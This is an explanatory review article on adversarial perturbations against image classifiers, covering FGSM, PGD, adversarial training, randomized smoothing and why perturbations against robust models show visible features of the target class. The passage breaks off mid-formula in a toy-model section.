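# Why adversarial perturbations against robust image models show visible features of the target concept

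## Adversarial perturbations and robust training, 2013 to 2018

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed from a machine-learning model and kept within a small size limit, that alters the model's output. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph can make an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence, even though the picture looks the same to a person. The pattern looks like noise when it is computed against an ordinary classifier, but tends to show recognisable parts of the target class when the classifier has been trained to resist such patterns. Researchers disagree over why this happens and whether those visible parts also explain how a pattern computed on one model can cause errors in another.

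Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces attacks on linear spam filters back to before 2010. Work on deep networks grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that small changes to a series of unrelated photographs could make AlexNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, label them all "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

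### Pixels, gradients and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, one per pixel. A colour photograph at 224 × 224 has 150,528, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. From here on, "pixel" means any one of these numbers. An image is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, or a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a perturbation $\delta$ is a vector of the same length that the attacker adds to it.

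The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores for an image $x$ fit its correct label $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel, the change in loss when that pixel changes slightly. Computing it takes little compute because it uses the same calculation as training. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image.

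The limit on a perturbation's size is called the budget, $\varepsilon$, and researchers usually measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, but each by at most $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 size is the length of the perturbation vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

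Both budgets are imperfect stand-ins for "a person would not notice". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier.

An attacker who wants any wrong answer makes an untargeted perturbation by raising the loss on the correct label. To get a specific class $t$, the attacker makes a targeted perturbation by lowering the loss on $t$. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the targeted perturbation of smallest ℓ2 length that made the network output the chosen label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Most later work instead fixes a maximum perturbation size and searches for the most damaging perturbation within that limit.

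### Why many tiny changes add up

How can a change of a percent or two per pixel overturn a confident answer? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight $w_i$ per pixel. Say that a positive score means "7" and a negative one "3". Changing pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$ moves the score by $w_i\delta_i$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best by moving every pixel the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. To raise the score:

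$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \cdot \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

To lower the score, the attacker flips the sign of each pixel's change. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

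Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. An image with a score of +2 is a fairly clear "7". The attack lowers the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92, to −1.92, and the model now labels the image a "3". If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is too little to change the label. The two perturbations are the same size, but the first has 28 times the effect of the second. With 150,528 pixels, the factor is about 388.

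The same effect occurs on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and the sign-of-the-weights perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also noted that this perturbation, the best possible one for that model, does not look to a person as if it has anything to do with 3s and 7s.

### From one step to projected gradient descent

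Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are built from components that make them nearly linear over short distances. If so, the input gradient can serve the same role as the weights of a linear model, and a single step should achieve most of the possible increase in the loss $L$. The fast gradient sign method takes that step by adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image. At the same budget of 0.25, it made a deep MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images.

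One long step trusts the gradient at the starting point too far, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if a step takes it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it has to stay between 92 and 108. Four upward steps of size 2 bring it to 108, and a fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it exceeds that length. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with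 $t$ and subtracts the step.

PGD can only find local maxima of the loss, so a better perturbation may exist elsewhere in the region. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were almost equal. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results support the conjecture for typical images but do not prove it.

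### Adversarial training

If an attack is a maximisation, a defence can be a minimisation wrapped around it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on these perturbed images. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current model, updates $\theta$ on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. A robust model is one trained or built so that perturbations within a stated budget rarely change its output. A standard model is one trained only for accuracy on unaltered data.

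The strength of the inner search matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on single-step perturbations and cut the error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then compared three ways of training the same large network on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The entries are percentages of test images classified correctly.

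| Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On single-step perturbations | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD perturbations (7 steps) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network in the middle row did better on single-step perturbations than on clean photographs because it had overfitted to the narrow family of patterns that one step produces. PGD still fooled it every time. Only the model in the last row is usefully robust, and even it misclassifies more than half of the attacked images and is about eight points less accurate on clean ones. On MNIST, an easier problem, the same method kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tried, at a budget of 0.3. Small networks trained this way sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

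Adversarial training has lasted. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, still call it the most reliable defence.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Attackers had broken many earlier defences soon after publication, and a model that withstands PGD might still fail against a stronger attack. Randomized smoothing is a second way to make a classifier robust, and it comes with a proof. It can use any base classifier $f$. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common class.

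The reason this helps is that a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can barely change the vote. Cohen and colleagues, improving on two earlier and looser bounds, worked out exactly how far the image can move. If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no perturbation shorter in ℓ2 length than

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

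can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof asks which base classifier, among all those consistent with the observed votes, would be easiest to fool. It is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and if even that one keeps its majority then so does every other.

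The procedure estimates a neural network's vote shares by sampling, because they cannot be computed exactly. Its guarantee therefore holds with a probability that more samples can raise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against perturbations of length 0.5, and for 12% at length 3.0 with a noisier model. The method requires a base classifier that copes with Gaussian noise, but no adversarial training. If an effect also appears in smoothed models, training on PGD perturbations therefore cannot be its only cause.

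### Transfer

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can compute the gradients of the model under attack, but this often isn't necessary. The attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then try it on a victim, a different model whose internals may be unknown. The perturbation transfers if it works on the victim. In targeted transfer, the victim must output the class the attacker chose, while in untargeted transfer any wrong class counts.

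Szegedy and colleagues noticed from the start that perturbations made for one network can also fool another. They split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations computed on the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the perturbations by roughly half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of matching size caused only 2.7%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on commercial services that uses this transfer. It reports that adversarial examples made with a surrogate model, trained using 800 queries, were misclassified 96% of the time by a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89% of the time by one hosted by Google.

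Targeted transfer was much harder. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that targeted perturbations made with the methods then in use almost never made the victim predict the target label. They got a large proportion to do so only by computing each perturbation on several surrogates at once. A perturbation may be able to cause a misclassification while having very little in common with what the victim has learned, but it presumably needs more in common to lead two unrelated models to the same wrong class.

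In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, untargeted PGD perturbations at this budget transferred best between models trained the same way. Perturbations made on one standard network reduced a second standard network's accuracy to 0.0%, while those made on a robust network left a standard network at 79.7%. A robust network's accuracy fell to 64.2% under perturbations made on another robust network, but stayed at 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, under those made on a standard network.

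### What researchers believed by 2018

By then, researchers had proposed several explanations but hadn't agreed on one. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the misclassified points form "pockets". Random sampling almost never hits these pockets because they are so rare, but they are scattered so densely that one lies near every image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the models' near-linearity was enough to explain adversarial examples. Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation, because Mądry and colleagues later found effective perturbations that point partly against the input gradient. In a linear model, moving against the gradient would only help the classifier.

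Other explanations of adversarial examples were geometric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the data manifold, the small region of all possible pixel arrays in which natural images lie. Its dimension is far lower than that of the surrounding space, so many directions lead off it into regions where training never constrained the classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. They trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that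 sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that this doesn't depend on the network. If a model misclassifies 1% of the points on a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, wherever the errors lie. They left open whether photographs behave the same way. There is some reason to doubt it, since adversarial training produces moderately robust classifiers of real images, which a strict geometric barrier would rule out.

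Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, wrote that earlier work tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high dimension or by statistical fluctuations in the training data. They were arguing for a rival view, and their summary is somewhat oversimplified, because Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed linearity partly to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, which pure flukes would not do. Still, none of the earlier explanations gave any reason to expect a recognisable picture in a perturbation, and researchers working with standard models had little cause to look for one. An early hint of such structure appeared in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues briefly noted that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become more localised and easier to interpret. In 2018 Tsipras, Santurkar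 and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported something similar for the input gradients of robust models.

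## Perturbations against robust classifiers look like the target class: findings from 2018 to 2021

Tsipras and colleagues mention that, by 2015, Goodfellow had already seen the target class appear in adversarial perturbations against MNIST classifiers built from radial basis functions. These classifiers score an image by its distance from learned reference points, and they had no robust training. This early case may depend on their unusual design, since lowering the distance to a reference point that resembles a 3 presumably makes the image itself more like a 3.

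A hint from more ordinary networks came from Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a penalty to the training loss, so that training minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

The second term is the squared length of the input gradient, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the input gradient is short, a slight change to any pixel barely changes the loss, so the network should be harder to attack even though its training involves no attacks. The penalty dates from 1992. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried it on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters.

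They then ran two targeted attacks. One repeats small gradient-sign steps towards the target. The other changes one or two pixels at a time, choosing those that raise the target's probability and lower the other classes' probabilities. Both attacks can make any of the networks output the target if they are allowed to change the image enough, so the success rate is a poor way to compare the networks. Against the penalised network, many 0s and 1s turned into passable versions of the target digit, and the attacks on house numbers and letters gave similar results. In a pilot study, 11 people also found these images more convincing than those made against other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that attacks on such a network could serve as explanations of what it had learned.

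They did not think adversarial training had the same effect. Their adversarially trained networks had only slightly clearer input gradients than standard ones, and they concluded that adversarial training probably works in a different way, though they wanted a larger study. But they had trained on single-step perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues found that this could leave a network defenceless against PGD, so their adversarially trained networks may not have been very robust.

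### Gradient maps and large perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues trained on PGD perturbations instead, and the effect was much stronger. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that merges many classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They used this subset because adversarial training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes was too demanding. On each dataset, they compared a standard model with one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and one against ℓ2.

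Their first experiment displayed the input gradient of the loss as an image. These gradient maps look like noise for the standard models, but for the robust models they show the edges and other visible parts of the object in the photograph. The only processing was rescaling the values and, for colour images, clipping those more than three standard deviations from the mean. Earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get equally clear images from a standard network.

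Linear classifiers help explain why robust models' gradient maps lack speckle. A linear classifier's gradient map is its list of weights, multiplied by a factor that varies between images. Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. The standard one gave some weight to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only the strongly correlated pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by at most the attack budget times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. That sum was 41.1 for the standard classifier and 13.7 for the robust one, so a budget of 0.2 allows shifts of up to 8.2 and 2.7 respectively. Adversarial training removes the weights that help the attacker more than they help the classifier, which also removes the speckle from the map. This doesn't explain why a deep network's map follows the outline of a dog.

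A gradient map is also limited evidence because it shows where the loss is sensitive to changes, and an outline of the dog already in the photograph is not a feature of any other class. Seeing what the gradient adds to an image requires following it. In their second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from test images with a large budget, raising the loss on the correct label. This produced noisy versions of the original photographs when run against the standard models, but visible characteristics of another class when run against the robust ones. Many of the images from the robust models could pass for members of that class.

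These well-known pictures needed much larger perturbations than the models had trained on. The table gives both perturbation budgets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Size measure | Training budget | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
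| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, an ℓ2 length of 1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph changes each pixel value by about 0.7 on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would notice. A length of 40 changes each value by about 26, which is easy to see. Tsipras and colleagues say that perturbations this large can change an image's true class, and that training against them would be impossible.

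The larger budgets are hard to avoid because a robust model's prediction mostly stays the same within the training budget. An attacker who wants to reach another class usually has to exceed it. In the MNIST row with equal budgets, for instance, most attacks on the robust model fail. But the larger size changes what the pictures show. If a picture now looks like a bird, a model that labels it "bird" has not made much of a mistake. The pictures therefore show which way the gradient leads over a long distance, not that small, harmful perturbations of robust models contain a recognisable bird.

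The large perturbation budget alone can't explain why the images made against robust models resemble another class, because Tsipras and colleagues used the same budgets on standard models and still got noise. They judged the resemblance by eye, without a numerical measure, and called their work on gradient maps exploratory. Tests with human viewers are a separate line of work.

Some earlier defences had seemed robust only because their gradients were useless to an attacker, so PGD failed to find errors that existed. The pictures make it less likely that adversarial training also works by hiding the gradient, because following a robust model's gradient does eventually lead to images of other classes.

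In a third experiment, Tsipras and colleagues blended each original photograph with its large-budget version in varying proportions. The blends formed a smooth and fairly plausible sequence from one class to the other. Until then, such sequences had mostly come from generative models, which learn to produce new images. In one kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the resemblance arises because GANs and adversarial training both combine a minimisation with an opposing maximisation, but they did not test this.

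They explained all three results by invariance. People classify a photograph the same way when its pixels change slightly. Adversarial training makes a model similarly insensitive, so it has to rely on patterns closer to the ones people use. They supported this with a toy model in which accuracy and robustness require different features. The explanation is a reasonable first guess, but a model that ignores some of the same changes as people doesn't necessarily use the same features for everything else.

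### Matching one particular image

A perturbation aimed at a class leaves open what the model has learned about anything more specific than the class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, aimed at single images instead. They worked with the representation $R(x)$, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. It is much shorter than the list of pixels, and the final layer turns it into class scores with a linear formula. Starting from an image $x_1$, they searched for the perturbation that brings its representation as close as possible to that of another image $x_2$:

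$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With a standard ResNet-50 image network, the search succeeded while $x_1'$ still looked almost exactly like $x_1$, so two pictures with nothing visible in common can have nearly the same representation. With a robust ResNet-50, $x_1'$ came to resemble $x_2$, not exactly, but with its main content recognisable. This happened whether the search started from other photographs or from random noise.

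It also appeared when $x_2$ belonged to a class missing from the training data, or was a structured random pattern instead of a photograph. So the robust network's representation held more than a stock picture of each class it had learned. It preserved much of what is visible in an image, including details its training task didn't require.

These searches were even less restricted than those of Tsipras and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues trained the network with an ℓ2 budget of 3, then ran the search for 10,000 steps with a budget of 1,000. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images of this size can be at most 388 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a budget of 1,000 does not restrict the search.

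However, they also repeated the search with real limits on the size of the perturbation, which produced some of the most useful evidence in the early papers. On the standard network, a small perturbation was enough to get close to the target representation. On the robust network, the distance to the target stayed large until the budget was far above the one used in training. Yet some visible features of the target appeared even when the search had to stay close to the starting image and matched the target poorly. This suggests that these features are present from the start of the path and don't require an enormous budget. The researchers again judged the features by eye.

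Engstrom and colleagues also used PGD to maximise one number of the representation at a time. On the robust network, maximising a given number added the same visible feature to every starting image, such as stripes for one number and red limbs for another. The test photographs with the highest values for a given number tended to show the same feature, and this check doesn't rely on perturbation. On the standard network, the results looked meaningless, and adding random shifts and rotations to the search, which favours smoother pictures, helped only a little.

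The robust training that gave the networks these properties also lowered their accuracy on clean images, from 98.0% to 92.4% on Restricted ImageNet and from 76.1% to 57.9% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Against PGD perturbations of ℓ2 length 3, it raised accuracy from 4.7% to 81.9% on Restricted ImageNet and from 0.1% to 35.2% on the full dataset.

### Using a classifier to make images

If following the gradient of a robust classifier adds the features of a class, the classifier should be able to generate images of that class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to its training images and sampled a blurry starting image from it. They then ran targeted PGD towards the class for 60 steps, with an ℓ2 budget of 40. The ImageNet model, trained with a budget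 of 3, produced varied and fairly realistic pictures, although it classified only 45% of photographs correctly. In a separate demonstration on Restricted ImageNet, they turned photographs into other classes with a budget of 300, which is enough to change every pixel value by almost 200 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Unlike the earlier papers, this one reports numerical scores for its images, and the two scores give opposite rankings of the robust classifier and BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN's and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on this measure, with 36.0 against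 BigGAN's 7.4.

Santurkar and colleagues explained the disagreement by noting that their pictures are themselves adversarial examples. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so the separate classifier may label the pictures with unwarranted confidence. This is a reason to distrust any classifier as a measure of how much a perturbation looks like its target, because a high score could come from the visible content, from some other pattern that both models respond to, or from both.

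With small changes to the objective, they also used the same gradient to fill in missing regions of photographs, sharpen low-resolution images and turn crude sketches of animals into something like photographs. They chose the test images at random, so the results are unlikely to be a few lucky cases. The gain was small in the sharpening task, where the standard measure of closeness to the true image was 21.53 for the robust model and 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, an ordinary resizing formula.

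Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then followed the gradient to turn images of one into the other. This worked with a model trained against ℓ2 perturbations, adding or removing stripes. It failed with a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, because that model seemed to have associated "horse" with blue sky. The gradient of a robust model shows whichever visible pattern the model relies on, and that pattern may be in the background. When the target class looks right in these experiments, the classification task was probably too varied to solve from backgrounds alone.

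### Other kinds of robustness, and less of it

All of these robust models came from adversarial training, so the effect might have been peculiar to that method. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) looked for it under randomized smoothing. The effect has since been called perceptually aligned gradients, the term used in their title. A model has such gradients if following them from an input towards a class adds features that a person associates with that class. A gradient map that outlines the object already in the image doesn't meet this definition by itself.

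The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise added, and with no adversarial examples. Kaur and colleagues estimated the gradient of the smoothed classifier by averaging the base network's gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image:

$$g = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x\, s_t(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $s_t$ is the base network's score for the target class $t$, and each $\eta_i$ is a fresh noise sample. After 300 steps along $g$ with an ℓ2 budget of 40, the images showed clear features of the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. A standard network given the same budget produced grainy versions of the starting photograph. The effect therefore does not require adversarial training.

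At a low noise level ($\sigma = 0.25$), the attack scattered fragments of the target class across the image. At a higher level ($\sigma = 1$), which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, it tended to produce one coherent object. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues also chose to raise the target's raw score because this produced more convincing pictures than lowering the usual loss. The quality of the pictures therefore partly reflects how the researchers ran the attack, though this choice doesn't create the contrast with the standard network.

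*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) bears on how much robustness the effect needs. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked each with ten steps of PGD. The entries are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training budget | Unaltered images | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
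| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

The model trained at 1/255 is as accurate as the standard one and almost as vulnerable to attacks at 8/255. Nevertheless, Aggarwal and colleagues found that its gradient maps followed the object in the photograph. Untargeted attacks at 32/255 on all four adversarially trained models often produced pictures of another class, such as a dog from a cat or a car from a truck, while attacks on the standard model produced only noise. The largest visible change thus seems to come with the first small increase in robustness. The model trained at 1/255 is still more robust than the standard one, because it withstood about a third of the attacks at 4/255, four times the perturbation size used in its training, while the standard model withstood practically none.

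They also tested whether the weaker models had learned anything more useful, and found that more robustness was not always better. In one task, networks trained only on species labels had to draw a box around the bird in a photograph. A standard network placed the box acceptably in 60.4% of cases, while networks trained with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 did so in 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%. In another task, networks that had learned digits from house numbers had to read MNIST digits. The standard network got 54.0% right, the one trained at 1/255 got 76.0%, and the one trained at 8/255 got 69.3%. These scores don't measure how much a perturbation looks like its target, but they suggest that some of the benefits that come with perceptually aligned gradients appear at budgets too small to give much protection.

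Later work used both findings. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small perturbations so that it remains accurate, and lets the user set the layout with a mask. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applies a robust classifier to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. The classifier's gradients steer those steps towards a chosen class, and they again look more meaningful than a standard classifier's gradients.

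### Visible patterns from standard models

By 2019, many of these researchers, including Santurkar and colleagues, described recognisable perturbations as unique to robust classifiers. Perturbations against standard models looked like noise, which seemed to show that those models' features have little to do with human perception.

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues challenged that reading. They found it paradoxical that a network misaligned with human perception could be so good at a task that people defined. They also objected to the usual evidence, which came from perturbations computed for a single photograph. Such a perturbation only has to work on that photograph, so it can exploit quirks of that photograph and may reveal little about the model in general.

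They therefore computed a single perturbation $p$ that had to work on many images at once:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(\text{the model labels } x + p \text{ as } t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p\|_2 \le 10.$$

The average covers 256 random ImageNet photographs and one "seed" image. At each step, the algorithm computes gradients on a small batch of these images and combines them, giving half the weight to the seed. It keeps running averages of the combined gradient across steps, uses them to update $p$, and shrinks $p$ whenever it exceeds the budget. It continues until the average probability of the target reaches 0.8.

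Earlier researchers had computed "universal" perturbations, which make a network misclassify most images. These contain regular shapes but no recognisable objects. Jalwana and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a target class, since a universal perturbation may send each image to a different wrong class. When they fixed a target, recognisable patterns emerged from VGG-16, a standard network. For the target "nail", nail-like shapes gradually appeared. They limited the perturbation to a length of 10, a quarter of what Tsipras and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues allowed on photographs of this size. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by about 7 of its 255 steps.

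A simplified calculation gives one possible reason why using many images helps. Suppose that the gradient for each photograph consists of a part of length 1 that is the same for all photographs, and a part of length 10 that points in a random direction for each. For one photograph, the random part hides the shared part. In a plain average over 256 photographs, the shared part still has length 1, but the random parts mostly cancel and shrink to about 10/√256 ≈ 0.6, so the shared part dominates. Jalwana and colleagues did not measure these two parts, and their algorithm doesn't take a plain average, since the seed counts for so much. But the calculation shows how a standard model could have learned something recognisable about the class and still produce noise for every single image.

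There are several reasons for caution. After the first stage, a refinement procedure finds the regions of the perturbation that most strongly activate the network's deeper layers, amplifies them fivefold and erases the rest before the optimisation resumes. This procedure uses only the network's own activity, but it favours compact shapes over scattered ones. Jalwana and colleagues say that recognisable patterns emerge before this step and that the step makes them clearer. They also set the 0.8 threshold according to how clear the patterns looked. VGG-16 may also be an easy case. Engstrom and colleagues remark that VGG networks tend to give better visualisations than other standard networks, although their own attempts to visualise single components of VGG-16 still gave much worse results than a robust network did.

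*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) extended the same group's method to attacks on a whole category. For instance, one perturbation makes a network label ostriches as German shepherds but mostly doesn't change its labels for jellyfish. The group again reports regular visible patterns in the perturbations, and argues that the attack exploits correlations between the visible features of the two classes. In the 2020 paper, they wrote that such patterns "drastically weaken" the case for misalignment, but in 2021 they wrote only that the patterns weaken it.

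The two papers undermine the claim that standard models have no recognisable features of the target class. That claim was already doubtful, because researchers had long been able to draw recognisable pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images. Jalwana and colleagues produced such pictures without directly constraining the perturbation in this way. But their result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues' observation that, for a single photograph, the gradient leads to visible features of another class in a robust model and to noise in a standard one. A standard network can contain a recognisable pattern for "nail" and still change its answer because of something else, and an ordinary attack will use whatever changes the answer most easily. An explanation therefore has to cover why robust training makes the visible features dominate the gradient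 for each individual image, and what the noise in a standard model's gradient consists of.

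## What these perturbations imply about the features models use: the dispute since 2019

The noise in a standard model's gradient may consist of many faint patterns that predict the label. If so, robust training could bring out the visible features just by making the faint ones too risky to use. Tsipras and colleagues developed this idea in a toy model in 2018, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it on images a year later. Critics soon showed that the noise also contains other things, and a 2025 proposal attributes the noise to how networks store what they have learned.

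### Ten thousand weak signals and one strong one

In the toy model, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a list of $d+1$ numbers. The first number, $x_1$, equals the label with probability 0.95 and is otherwise its opposite. Each of the other $d$ numbers comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. Each weak number has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak numbers and ignores $x_1$ is therefore more accurate than one that relies on $x_1$.

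An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can move every weak number by 0.06 against the label. This change is small next to each number's natural spread of 1, but it moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the averaging classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same budget barely changes $x_1$, which has to move by more than 1 before its sign flips.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this. Any classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most

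$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

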